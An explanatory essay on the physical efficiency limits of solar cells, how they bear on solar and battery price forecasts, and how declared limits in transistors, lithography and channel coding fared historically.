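Silicon is an indirect semiconductor, which means that an electron in it can drop into a hole and emit a photon only if the crystal's vibrations take part at the same moment. This seldom happens, so another process, *Auger recombination*, dominates. In this process, an electron that drops into a hole passes its energy to a third particle, another electron or hole, which soon loses it as heat. Because three particles have to meet, the rate rises roughly with the cube of their density. A cell needs a high density of electrons and holes to reach a high voltage, so the loss grows very quickly as the voltage rises. Glunz (2014) identified Auger recombination as the limiting intrinsic loss in silicon cells.

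In 2013, Richter, Hermle and Glunz calculated a maximum efficiency of 29.43%, accounting for Auger recombination, for a cell of undoped silicon 110 micrometres thick. This thickness is a compromise between two losses. A thinner cell would let more infrared light escape, because silicon absorbs it weakly, and a thicker one would give electrons and holes more material in which to recombine.

Like the semiempirical limit of the 1950s, this ceiling depends on a measured property of silicon, but purer crystals cannot remove Auger recombination. The ceiling has changed little with better measurements. Niewelt, Steinhauser and colleagues revised the Auger rate in 2022 and calculated a ceiling of 29.4%, and two other recalculations gave 29.47% and 29.56%.

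The optical assumption in these estimates may be easier to avoid. They assume that the cell's surface scatters light in random directions, which lengthens the light's path through the silicon. In 2019 Bhattacharya proposed a structure that would trap light more effectively and raise the efficiency limit to as much as 31.07%. No silicon cell has yet exceeded the lower limit from the earlier estimates.

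A forecaster's estimate of how much a solar cell can still improve depends heavily on which limit they use. LONGi's 28.13% cell could improve its output by about 17% if the ceiling is silicon's Shockley–Queisser limit of 33.0%, but by less than 5% if the ceiling is 29.4%.

The record has also not slowed smoothly. The University of New South Wales (UNSW) reached 25.0% in 1999, and by 2014 the record had risen only to 25.6%. *Towards the efficiency limits of silicon solar cells* (2015) called parasitic losses, which a better-built cell would avoid, "a major roadblock" to higher efficiency. The record then rose another 2.5 points in twelve years. LONGi's best cells avoid one loss by having all their electrical contacts on the back, where they cast no shadow on the silicon. Someone fitting an S-curve to the silicon records in 2014 might well have put the ceiling at about 26%, more than 2 points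 below the efficiency of a cell that now exists. The physical calculation published in 2013 gave a much better estimate.

### Splitting sunlight between two materials

A tandem cell reduces the largest loss in an ordinary silicon cell, which is the energy that photons carry above the band gap. In the example at the start of the derivation, photons of 0.8, 1.5 and 3 eV struck a material with a band gap of 1.1 eV, and the material captured 2.2 eV of their combined 5.3 eV.

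Adding a second material, with a band gap of 1.7 eV, on top of the first lets the cell keep more of the energy. The top layer absorbs the 3 eV photon and keeps 1.7 eV instead of 1.1. The 1.5 eV photon has too little energy to free an electron there, so it passes through to the lower layer, which keeps 1.1 eV. The 0.8 eV photon passes through both. Together the layers keep 2.8 eV, or 53% of the total, up from 42% with the first material alone. The 1.7 eV material has to be on top because the 1.1 eV material would absorb both usable photons and leave none for the layer below.

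By the same calculation, adding the 1.7 eV layer raises the ultimate efficiency from 44% to 57% over the whole spectrum of a 6000 kelvin black-body sun. The share of the sunlight's energy lost as surplus heat falls from 35.5% to 22.4%. The share carried by photons below 1.1 eV stays at 20.6% because neither layer can absorb them.

Manufacturers usually connect the two layers in series, so the same current flows through both and their voltages add. In the figures from Green and colleagues, the 27.8% silicon cell produces up to 42.6 milliamps per square centimetre and up to 0.745 volts. A LONGi tandem with a perovskite layer on top of silicon produces only 21.1 milliamps per square centimetre, because the layers share the available photons, but its voltage reaches 2.00 volts and its efficiency is 34.85%. A series connection also makes the design less tolerant of mismatch, since the layer that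 frees fewer electrons limits the current through both.

In July 2026, LONGi (2026) announced a silicon–perovskite tandem cell with an efficiency of 35.5%, certified by the European Solar Test Installation. Its tandem record in November 2023 was 33.9%. LONGi puts the theoretical limit for this type of cell at up to 43%, which leaves up to 7.5 points of room for improvement, far more than silicon has alone.

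### More layers and concentrated light

A stack can have more than two layers. With an unlimited number, each absorbing its own narrow band of photon energies, it would lose almost nothing as surplus heat, but it would still have to emit light for the same reason a single cell does. Alexis De Vos and Herman Pauwels studied this case in 1981. The limit is 68.7% for a stack in unconcentrated sunlight. It rises to 86.8% if lenses or mirrors surround the stack with light as intense as that at the sun's surface.

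Even 86.8% is below the 95% limit set by the second law. De Vos and Pauwels showed that an infinite stack can reach 95%, but only if its efficiency is measured against the light it absorbs minus the light it emits. Each layer must also operate very close to its open-circuit voltage, where the stack emits nearly as much light as it absorbs and delivers almost no power.

The highest efficiency in the tables from Green and colleagues is 47.6%, which the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems (Fraunhofer ISE) measured in May 2022 for a cell with four absorbing materials. The cell is about 2 mm across, and it received light 665 times as intense as direct sunlight. The efficiency of a concentrator cell like this one counts only the light that arrives straight from the sun. Lenses cannot focus the scattered light from the rest of the sky, which a flat panel can use. Green and colleagues estimate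 that multiplying such figures by 0.8746 corrects for the difference, which lowers 47.6% to 41.6%.

The correction also makes concentration look less valuable. NREL built two cells, each with six absorbing materials, with very similar band gaps. One reached 39.2% without concentration, and the other reached 47.1% at 143 times normal intensity. The correction lowers the second figure to 41.2%. The remaining advantage of 2 percentage points is smaller than the margin of error on either measurement.

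A higher limit does not ensure a more efficient cell. EPFL's *Record efficiency for perovskite-silicon triple-junction solar cells* describes a cell with two perovskite layers on silicon and a certified efficiency of 30.02%. Its designers, who have raised the efficiency rapidly from 13% in 2018, say in Optics and Photonics News' *Record-Breaking Triple-Junction Solar Cells* that such cells could reach "well above 40%". But the cell is still more than 5 percentage points behind the best tandem, which has one layer fewer and a lower limit. Each extra layer has to absorb the right share of the light and pass on the current from its neighbours, so efficiency can be lost in more places.

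### Two electrons from one photon

Another way to exceed the Shockley–Queisser limit is to get two electrons from one energetic photon. In *singlet fission*, which occurs in certain organic molecules, a molecule absorbs a photon and shares the energy with a neighbour, so that each holds roughly half. If both halves free an electron, energy that would have become heat adds to the current instead.

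Under the black-body sun, about 30% of the photons that a 1.1 eV cell absorbs carry more than 2.2 eV, enough to excite two electrons. An ideal cell that excited two electrons with each of these photons would produce about 30% more current.

*External Quantum Efficiency Above 100% in a Singlet-Exciton-Fission-Based Organic Photovoltaic Cell* (Congreve and colleagues, 2013) demonstrated singlet fission in a working device. At its best wavelength, the cell delivered 109 electrons for every 100 photons that struck it, direct evidence that the assumption of one electron per photon does not always hold. However, the result applied to one colour of light, and the cell as a whole was much less efficient than an ordinary silicon panel. Singlet fission still has no category of its own in the record tables from Green and colleagues. The mechanism has been demonstrated, but forecasters have little basis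 for predicting when, or whether, it will improve the best cells.

### Headlines about broken limits

In September 2026, the German science site Forschung und Wissen reported LONGi's 35.5% tandem cell in *Neue Solarzelle durchbricht physikalische Grenze von Silizium* ("New solar cell breaks through silicon's physical limit"). The article correctly explains that the cell has a second absorbing layer and that the limit of about 29% applies to pure silicon, yet it concludes that silicon's once immovable limit has been broken.

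LONGi's tandem cell has exceeded 29.4% efficiency, the limit for cells that use silicon alone, and 33.7%, the limit for cells that use any single material. Neither limit applies to tandem cells. The limit for this tandem is near 43%, and the cell is well below it. The best silicon-only and single-material cells also remain below their respective limits.

A flat silicon cell at 30% would mean that the Auger calculation was based on the wrong recombination rate or too low an estimate of how well a cell can trap light, but it would not affect Shockley and Queisser's result. A flat silicon cell at 34%, under the standard spectrum and with no second absorber, would violate their limit and be much more surprising. If the measurement held up, physicists would have to find which of the 1961 assumptions the cell did not meet. If it met them all, they would have to question the thermodynamics.

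Solar cells had also passed 33.7% before 2026. pv magazine's *Longi achieves 34.85% efficiency for two-terminal tandem perovskite solar cell* called the 34.85% result the first certified efficiency above the single-junction limit for a two-junction cell, but LONGi's own history of its records includes 33.9% in 2023 and 34.6% in 2024. Cells with more junctions had passed 33.7% long before. Green and colleagues list two from 2013, at 37.9% and 38.8%, both without concentrated light.

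### From a record cell to a working panel

A solar panel, or module, contains many connected cells and is less efficient than the best of them. It needs gaps between the cells, an insulating border and wiring, and a manufacturer has to reproduce the quality of a small sample over a square metre or more. The results that pv magazine reports from the 2026 edition of the efficiency tables show how much this costs each technology:

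| Technology | Cell | Small module | Larger module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 28.1% (140 cm²) | – | 26.4% (1.9 m²) |
| Perovskite | 28.0% (0.05 cm²) | 22.1% (0.08 m²) | 19.3% (0.72 m²) |
| Silicon–perovskite tandem | 35.2% (1 cm²) | 31.4% (0.17 m²) | 29.4% (1.7 m²) |

Efficiency drops by less than 2 percentage points from cell to module for silicon, but by almost 9 for perovskite. The two cells are about equally efficient, but the perovskite cell has less than a two-thousandth of the silicon cell's area. Perovskite modules are improving, however. Joule Post's *Perovskite Solar Module Efficiency Hits 19.6% as UtmoLight and UNSW Scale Up* (2026) reports 19.6% for a module of 2.81 m², nearly four times the size of the 19.3% module. The tandem module is perhaps the most impressive entry, since a full-size panel at 29.4% already matches the theoretical maximum for a silicon-only cell.

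Even the silicon figures slightly overstate performance, because testers shaded the edges of the record cell and module, where performance is worst. The best unshaded silicon cell, also from LONGi, reached 27.8%. The commercial module that LONGi launched in June 2026 is less efficient, at 25.2%, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*.

Perovskites also degrade. Green and colleagues mark their perovskite records as "initial performance" or note that nobody had investigated the cell's stability, so those efficiencies are for new cells and may not last. One cause of degradation is a particular problem for tandems. Manufacturers mix iodine and bromine into the perovskite to give the top layer a large enough band gap, but the two tend to separate under prolonged light, which lowers the voltage.

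Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences found an additive that slows this separation. Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) reports that their tandem cell, a perovskite layer on an organic one, has a certified efficiency of 28.04% and kept 90% of its initial efficiency after 625 hours of continuous light. An outdoor panel might receive the equivalent of 1,000 hours of full sun a year. If the test lamp was as bright as the sun, the cell lost a tenth of its efficiency in about seven and a half months' worth of sunlight, whereas panels typically last 20 to 30 years.

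## Solar prices and installations under a fixed efficiency limit

Most buyers of solar panels care less about efficiency than about cost per watt, which is the cost of a panel divided by the power it produces in standard full sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre. The two are related by

cost per watt = cost per square metre ÷ (1,000 × efficiency).

The Shockley–Queisser limit caps only efficiency. It sets no minimum cost per square metre of panel, and most of the savings have come from reducing that cost.

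Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, estimate that the cost of making a typical silicon panel fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, a drop of 96% after inflation. Their figures also give the cost per square metre:

| Year | Panel efficiency | Per watt | Per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 8% | $29.07 | $2,326 |
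| 2001 | 13% | $4.08 | $530 |
| 2012 | 15.2% | $1.08 | $164 |
| 2026 | about 22% | $0.109 | $24 |

The last row uses the July 2026 benchmark price for panels exported from China, reported in *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026). It is a price rather than a manufacturing cost and is in current dollars, while the other rows are in 2015 dollars. The efficiency is slightly above the 21.5% benchmark for the monthly list of high-efficiency products in Chunduri's *TOP SOLAR MODULES Listing* (2026).

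By 2001, solar panels cost $4.08 per watt, although they were still only 13% efficient. A forecaster in 1980 who knew that silicon's efficiency limit was about 33%, and assumed that the cost per square metre of panel would stay fixed, would have predicted a higher minimum. Under that assumption, raising the efficiency from 8% to 33% would have cut the cost only to about $7 per watt. The efficiency limit was correct, but her prediction would have been wrong because the cost per square metre fell.

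The same calculation for today's panels gives a smaller saving. At $24 per square metre, a 22% panel costs 10.9 cents per watt. A perfect silicon panel, at 33%, would cost 7.3 cents, or a third less, if the cost per square metre stayed fixed. Halving the cost per watt through efficiency alone would take a 44% panel, which no single-junction cell can reach in ordinary sunlight. Any fall of more than a third therefore has to come partly from making the panel more cheaply.

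### Why panels became cheaper

Kavlak and colleagues began with an equation for the cost of a panel. In simplified form it is

*C* = (*S* + *M* + *F*) / (1,000 × *η* × *y*),

where *S*, *M* and *F* are the costs per square metre of silicon, other materials and running the factory, *η* is the efficiency, and *y* is the yield, the share of output that isn't faulty. Each cost has its own causes. Silicon cost, for example, depends on the price of silicon and on how much of it each panel uses. Factory cost per panel falls as plants grow, and in the model a plant ten times as large makes each panel with about 46% less spending on labour, electricity and equipment.

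Dividing the credit among these causes is hard because the saving from one change depends on the others. Doubling the efficiency of a $10-per-watt panel saves $5 per watt. If cheaper materials have already brought the panel down to $2 per watt, the same doubling saves $1. Kavlak and colleagues treated the changes as if they had happened together in tiny steps, and added up each cause's contributions across the steps.

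Between 1980 and 2001, silicon cost fell from $10.88 per watt to $0.56. The method represents these two costs by $3.48, an average suited to proportional change. Efficiency rose from 8% to 13%, and the natural logarithm of 13/8 is 0.486, so the method attributes 3.48 × 0.486, or $1.69, of the fall in silicon cost to efficiency. The same calculation gives about $1.90 for other materials and $2.40 for factory costs. Efficiency therefore accounts for roughly $6 of the total fall of $25, or 24%.

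| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per panel | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer faulty products | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

(A negative share means that the item raised costs.)

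Efficiency was the largest single cause of the fall in cost over the whole period, but the other causes together accounted for over three times as much of it. If efficiency had stayed at 8% and everything else had improved as it did, the cost in 2012 would have been $2.05 per watt according to the equation, still a fall of 93%.

The exact shares depend on the model. Gregory Nemet had earlier attributed 46% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, compared with 8% in the study by Kavlak and colleagues. Nemet assumed that every cost falls as factories grow, whereas Kavlak and colleagues exempted materials. Estimates of efficiency's share agree more closely for later years. Unni Pillai estimated a share for 2005 to 2012 similar to that of Kavlak and colleagues.

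Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, raises a different objection, that the method overlooks the "butterfly effect" of chance encounters between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. This doesn't change the accounting, but it limits its use in forecasting, because the table shows which costs fell and not whether the fall depended on a few lucky meetings. Kavlak and colleagues also examine the causes behind these cost changes, attributing 59% of the fall to research and development and 22% to economies of scale. They estimate that policies that enlarged the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, account for about 60% of the fall, but this rests on a rough assumption that private firms did half of the useful research.

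No comparable breakdown covers the years since 2012, but the equation allows a rough one. The July 2026 price is about 90% below the 2012 cost. Raising efficiency from 15.2% to 22% would alone have cut the cost per watt by 31%, to about 75 cents. Other factors must account for the remaining drop from 75 cents to 11, a factor of nearly seven.

Part of that price drop may not last, because prices can fall without production costs falling. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026), weak demand and sellers clearing their stock pushed panel prices down in July, and rising material costs then led manufacturers to ask for higher prices in August.

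### Installations and the International Energy Agency's projections

Forecasters have also underestimated how many solar panels people would install. The best-known cases are from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy and publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook*. A chart by A.E. Hoekstra, which Astral Codex Ten reproduces, compares the forecasts in successive editions with the capacity actually added. Edition after edition showed additions levelling off at about their current rate, but actual additions kept growing.

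Similarly, in the 2025 edition's Current Policies Scenario, which counts only policies already in place, annual additions stall at around their 2024 level and average 540 gigawatts until 2035, according to pv magazine. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives an average of 650 gigawatts for the more favourable of the report's two scenarios. The world added 605 gigawatts in 2025, 12% more than the year before, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). If additions kept growing by 12% a year, they would average nearly 1,200 gigawatts between 2026 and 2035.

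The IEA's standing reply to its critics is that these scenarios are not forecasts. Each one shows what would follow from a given set of policies, and governments keep changing their policies. The choice of scenario does affect the results. Evans and Viisainen (2024), in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*, report that the 2024 edition had solar becoming the world's largest source of electricity by 2033. In the Current Policies Scenario published a year later, coal keeps first place. If most new policies favoured solar, that may explain why the misses ran in one direction, but then anyone who uses the scenarios as forecasts should expect them to be too low.

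The agency does publish forecasts in a separate series of reports. *Renewables 2025* predicted additions of nearly 600 gigawatts for that year, which was very close, but the report came out in October, when most of the year had passed. Its forecast of 3.6 terawatts for 2025 to 2030, reported in pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), is a harder test. That averages 600 gigawatts a year, which implies almost no growth in annual additions after 2025.

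This forecast could turn out to be right. RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy shifts* attributes the agency's lower expectations mainly to the early end of US tax incentives and other changes in regulation. China installed 368 of the 605 gigawatts added in 2025, so one government's decisions can substantially change the world total.

The efficiency limit determines how much area the panels take up, but it had no part in any of these misses and would not cause a slowdown now. At 22% efficiency, 605 gigawatts of panels cover about 2,750 square kilometres, slightly more than Luxembourg. At 33% they would cover about 1,830. The world has room for either. In *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*, the IEA lists supply chains, grid connections, finance and policy as the obstacles.

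### Price floors in battery forecasts

If the efficiency limit is of so little use in predicting price, a forecaster might look for a limit on the price itself. Researchers have done this for lithium-ion batteries, whose average price fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to Colin McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF.

Forecasters often extend such trends with a learning curve, which assumes that the price falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the curve is extended indefinitely, the price approaches zero. Suppose a battery costs $300 per kilowatt-hour, including $60 of materials, and the price falls 16.5% with each doubling. After ten doublings, the curve gives a price of $49, which is less than the cost of the materials.

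Hsieh, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning only buys you so much*, removed this absurdity by applying the learning curve only to the part of the price above the cost of materials:

*P* = *M* + (*P*₀ − *M*₀) × (*V*/*V*₀)^*b*.

*P* is the price, *M* is the cost of the battery's active materials, *V* is cumulative production, and the subscript zeros mark starting values. The exponent *b* is about −0.26, or a 16.5% fall per doubling. In the example above, if materials stay at $60, the price after ten doublings is $100 instead of $49.

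Hsieh and colleagues applied the model to batteries containing nickel, manganese and cobalt (NMC), then the dominant type for electric cars. It projected a price of $143 per kilowatt-hour for 2025 and $124 for 2030, with the 2030 figure ranging from $93 to $140 depending on mineral prices. An ordinary learning curve gave $77. One published model without a floor, run on the same production figures, gave $33, which was below the projected cost of the materials. They concluded that NMC batteries were unlikely to fall to $100, the price at which electric cars were expected to compete without subsidies.

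BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) gives an average of $128 per kilowatt-hour for NMC packs in 2025. Hsieh and colleagues used 2017 dollars, and US consumer prices rose by about 30% between 2017 and 2025. Adjusted for that inflation, the 2025 price is a little under $100, about 30% below the model's figure for 2025. The unadjusted price is fairly close to the model's figure.

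The error most likely came from the floor itself, which was partly an extrapolation of mineral price trends rather than a purely physical minimum. The main projection assumed that the price of cobalt would rise by $13.30 per kilogram every year after 2016, so the cost of materials kept rising. With mineral prices held at their 2016 level, the model gave $93 for 2030, but Hsieh and colleagues thought this case quite unlikely.

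Manufacturers also avoided the floor by using lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries, which contain no nickel or cobalt. LFP packs averaged $81 in 2025. Hsieh and colleagues knew about LFP, but Chinese manufacturers were then moving from it to NMC, which stores more energy per kilogram, and the model assumed that the move would continue. The industry later went back to LFP. The paper did urge researchers to develop batteries made from cheaper minerals.

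Prices have since risen. The average pack cost $117 in 2026, up 5% after inflation, and LFP packs averaged $88, according to Joule Post. More expensive materials, which might set a floor on prices, were one cause. Others were strong demand for grid storage, new Chinese taxes and American tariffs. A pack cost $145 in North America and $88 in China, and a floor set by mineral prices could not explain most of that gap. BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027. Its head of battery supply chain research, Evelina Stoikou, told Kothari in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that such disturbances are typically too small to change the course of prices over five or ten years.

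A materials floor is sound when the product cannot be made without the material, chemistry or physics fixes the least amount needed, and there is good reason to think the material will not get much cheaper. The NMC floor met the first two conditions for NMC batteries but failed the first for batteries in general, much as the Shockley–Queisser limit does not apply to tandem cells. A forecaster who wants a floor for all batteries has to find the cheapest workable chemistry, including among those still in the laboratory. Hsieh and colleagues put the materials for a lithium–sulphur battery at only $14 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $53 to $57 for NMC, but such batteries lost capacity severely with use. New chemistries are not always cheaper. Joule Post gives $80 for a Chinese sodium-ion cell in 2026, against $58 for an LFP cell.

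### When land and labour cost more than panels

Cheap panels can make the efficiency limit more important. The cost of a solar farm also includes land, mounting frames, cables and installation, which depend largely on the area of the panels. A more efficient panel produces more watts from the same area and so lowers these costs per watt, while cheaper silicon lowers only the cost of the panel.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the other area-related costs come to $76 per square metre. With panels at $24, the total is $100. The table compares two improvements, free panels and panels that are 33% efficient at the same cost per square metre, using panel costs from 2012 and 2026:

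| | 2012 panel | 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cost per watt | $1.58 | $0.45 |
| With free panels | $0.50 | $0.35 |
| With 33% efficiency | $0.73 | $0.30 |

In 2012, making panels free would have saved the solar farm more than raising their efficiency to the 33% limit. With today's panels, reaching the limit would save more. If the panels were both free and 33% efficient, the farm in this example would cost 23 cents per watt. Single-junction silicon could not lower that cost further unless land or installation became cheaper, but a tandem panel could, because its efficiency limit is higher.

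The example leaves out grid connections and inverters, which convert a solar farm's output to alternating current. The cost of both depends mainly on power, so more efficient panels reduce it little. How much the efficiency limit restricts further cost reductions will depend on the share of the total cost that depends on area rather than power, which varies with land prices and wages.

Storage developers already face something similar. Tian Qingjun of the Chinese energy company Envision says that land costs have become an important constraint on returns from some storage projects in central and south-eastern China (陆, 2026, *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* ["Global storage battery pack prices rise 23%: how much room is left to cut costs next year?"]). Batteries that hold more energy in the same space save on land, cables and construction.

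A house has a fixed roof area. Forty square metres of roof can hold 8.8 kilowatts of panels at 22% efficiency, and single-junction silicon could never raise that above about 13.2 kilowatts, however cheap the panels became.

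## Limits declared in other technologies and what became of them

Silicon solar cells passed the semiempirical efficiency limit of the 1950s, while the Shockley–Queisser limit has held for more than sixty years. Two cases are weak evidence of how such limits usually turn out. Engineers and physicists have also declared limits in chipmaking, communication, microscopy and power generation, many of them old enough to compare with what people later built.

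### The smallest possible transistor

By 1971 the number of components on a chip had doubled every year for more than a decade. *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics* (Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972) calculated how small a transistor could be and still work.

The transistor they considered is a switch. Current flows from one terminal (the source) to another (the drain) through a strip of silicon called the channel, but only when a voltage on a third terminal, the gate, draws charge into the channel. A thin layer of silicon dioxide insulates the gate. The source and drain are each surrounded by a region with no mobile charge, whose thickness is

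*W* = √(2*ε*(*V* + *φ*) / (*qn*)).

Here *V* is the supply voltage, *φ* is the junction's built-in voltage, *ε* measures silicon's response to an electric field, *q* is the electron's charge and *n* is the concentration of impurity atoms. The channel must be at least 2*W* long, because if the two regions meet, current leaks through regardless of what the gate does.

Adding impurities makes *W* smaller, but the gate then needs a stronger field to switch the transistor on, and silicon dioxide breaks down somewhat above 6 million volts per centimetre. Hoeneisen and Mead allowed half that field. With a 2-volt supply, *W* came to 0.205 micrometres and the shortest channel to about 0.4 micrometres, a tenth the length of the shortest then in existence. Lower voltages allowed a channel as short as 0.15 micrometres. An even shorter channel would need oxide thinner than 5 nanometres, and electrons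 would tunnel through it. They envisaged chips with up to 30 million transistors per square centimetre, running at 10 to 30 megahertz, and expected the industry to reach the limit within a decade if growth continued at the same rate.

Intel's transistors of 2003 had channels about 0.05 micrometres long, a third of the shortest length in the 1972 calculation. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 has about 10 billion transistors per square centimetre, more than 300 times the predicted maximum, and runs at over a gigahertz. However, the industry took roughly three decades to reach the predicted maximum, which the trend had put one decade away. Intel's Pentium 4, released in 2000, still had only about 19 million transistors per square centimetre.

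Hoeneisen and Mead stressed that their limit applied only to flat silicon transistors with silicon dioxide insulation, "as we know them today." Intel's 2003 transistor broke the limit within that scope, since it was still flat and still used silicon dioxide. Manufacturers later changed the design, for example by wrapping the gate around a raised fin of silicon.

The calculation's weak point was its inputs. Hoeneisen and Mead wrote that they had chosen the maximum field "arbitrarily", and they expected their result to be accurate only to within a factor of two. They also ruled out oxides thinner than 5 nanometres because of tunnelling, but manufacturers used thinner ones and accepted the leakage. Tunnelling was a real obstacle, but the leakage became a serious problem only at about 1.2 nanometres, roughly a quarter of Hoeneisen and Mead's minimum. It led Intel to switch to a different insulator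 in 2007.

### The predicted end of optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a stencil onto a light-sensitive coating. In 1977, industry experts began to predict that light would soon reach the limit of how finely it could print, and that X-rays or electron beams would replace it before the end of the 1980s. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed the basis for these predictions from interviews with over a hundred people in the industry.

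The experts started from a standard formula in optics:

smallest feature = *k*₁ × wavelength / *NA*.

*NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens handles, and *k*₁ covers everything else, including the quality of the coating. With *k*₁ taken as 1, the shortest practical wavelength as about 240 nanometres and the largest aperture as 0.167, the result was 1.44 micrometres.

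The figure of 0.167 was based partly on the need to keep the image in focus. The depth over which an image stays sharp is 0.5 × wavelength / *NA*². Dividing this by the size of the smallest feature, with *k*₁ equal to 1, gives 0.5 / *NA*. Chipmakers wanted a depth at least three times the feature size, which requires an aperture no larger than 0.5 / 3, or 0.167. As they learned to control the process better, they came to accept a ratio of one to one, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. Nikon and Canon also designed lenses that the experts of 1977 had thought unachievable, and better coatings lowered *k*₁.

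| Case | Wavelength | *NA* | *k*₁ | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 436 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 µm |
| Limit predicted in 1977 | 240 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 µm |
| Research conditions, early 1990s | 240 nm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 µm |
| Later lenses immersed in water | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.25 | 0.036 µm |

Experts kept lowering their estimate of the smallest feature that chipmakers could print with light as the machines improved. By 1994 they put the limit at about 0.2 micrometres and expected chipmakers to stop using light for their most advanced products within three or four years. A few years later, *Limits of Computing*, a column in the computer magazine Byte, put the limit at about 0.1 micrometres, on the grounds that the wavelength could not exceed the size of the smallest feature. Resor, writing in the trade press, describes an industry roadmap that also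 had other methods replacing light at 0.1 micrometres, a plan the industry soon dropped.

Henderson concludes that predictions based on a technology's internal logic are likely to mislead, because its limits also depend on components, users and supporting technologies. That is fair for the 1977 forecast but too strong as a general rule, because the formula does contain a bound. Closely spaced lines split light into separate beams, and the closer the lines are, the wider the angle between the beams. A lens must collect at least two beams to form an image of the lines. The two can be no farther apart than opposite edges of the lens, so the spacing cannot be smaller than wavelength / (2*NA*). Engineers count half the spacing as the feature size, so *k*₁ cannot fall below ¼. *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography*, in Optics & Photonics News, reports that the industry has come very close to that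 value.

The bound assumes that the chipmaker prints all the lines in a single exposure. Printing every other line and then filling the gaps with a second exposure halves the spacing. From 2019 manufacturers also used 13.5-nanometre light for the finest layers, more than forty years after the first confident predictions that light had no future in chipmaking.

Markov sorts the limits on computing into five levels: fundamental physics, materials, devices, circuits and whole systems. He finds that "reasonably tight limits are rare" across them. The chip cases fit this pattern, because the figures that seemed to threaten progress depended on the lenses, coatings and safety margins of the time, which engineers could change. Communication engineers, however, have had a tight limit derived from first principles since 1948.

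### Shannon's limit and the codes that approached it

Any signal picks up noise on its way to a receiver, and the noise turns some of the ones into zeros and some of the zeros into ones. A sender can guard against this with a code, which adds extra bits that let the receiver find and correct the errors. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a channel of bandwidth *B* hertz, with a signal *S*/*N* times as strong as the noise, can carry at most

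*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

bits per second reliably. This maximum is the channel's capacity.

Shannon also proved that reliable codes exist for every rate below the capacity, and that a long code chosen at random will almost certainly work. No theorem similarly guarantees that anyone can find a material good enough to reach the Shockley–Queisser limit of 33.7%. But Shannon's proof gave engineers no practical way to decode. A receiver that compared the incoming signal with every possible 1,000-bit message would need about 10³⁰¹ comparisons.

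For two decades most coding theorists looked for codes with a neat algebraic structure. At a workshop in Florida in April 1971, one of them, Ned Weldon, gave what became known as the "coding is dead" talk. No written record of the workshop seems to survive. *Channel Coding*, a history of the field (Costello and Forney 2006), relies on the recollections of the engineer Robert Lucky, who remembered Weldon calling coding theorists a small, inbred group cut off from reality and showing a slide of rats kept too long in a pen.

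Weldon's pessimism had no theorem behind it, and Shannon's formula showed how much room was left. Costello and Forney give the gap between several methods and the limit, in decibels. The last column converts this into the signal power that each method needs compared with the theoretical minimum:

| Method | Gap to Shannon's limit | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| No coding | 7.8 dB | 6 times the minimum |
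| NASA's standard code, 1970s | 2.5 dB | 1.8 times |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.17 times |
| Best low-density parity-check code, 2001 | 0.04 dB | 1.01 times |

Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima announced turbo codes at a conference in Geneva in 1993. Their encoder sends the message with two sets of check bits, the second calculated from a shuffled copy of the message. The receiver has two decoders, one for each set. The first estimates how likely each bit is to be a one and passes the second only the information it does not already have. The second does the same in return, and after several rounds the estimates usually settle on the right message. Many researchers assumed that the inventors had miscalculated by 3 decibels, a factor of two in power, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year.

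The codes in the last row of the table are even stronger evidence against the pessimists of 1971, because Robert Gallager had invented low-density parity-check codes and a way to decode them by 1962. They required too much computation for the electronics of the time, and researchers forgot them for over thirty years. The 2001 code needed only one change to Gallager's design, letting some bits take part in more checks than others. At the 1971 workshop, the engineer Irwin Jacobs held up a chip and called it the future of coding. Costello and Forney estimate that electronics became about a million times faster between 1971 and 2006.

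A forecaster in 1971 could have used Shannon's limit to reject the claim that coding was finished, but not to predict that the next big advance would take 22 years. Today the limit is a good reason to expect little further improvement in codes for this kind of channel, since a perfect code would reduce the power needed by only about 1%.

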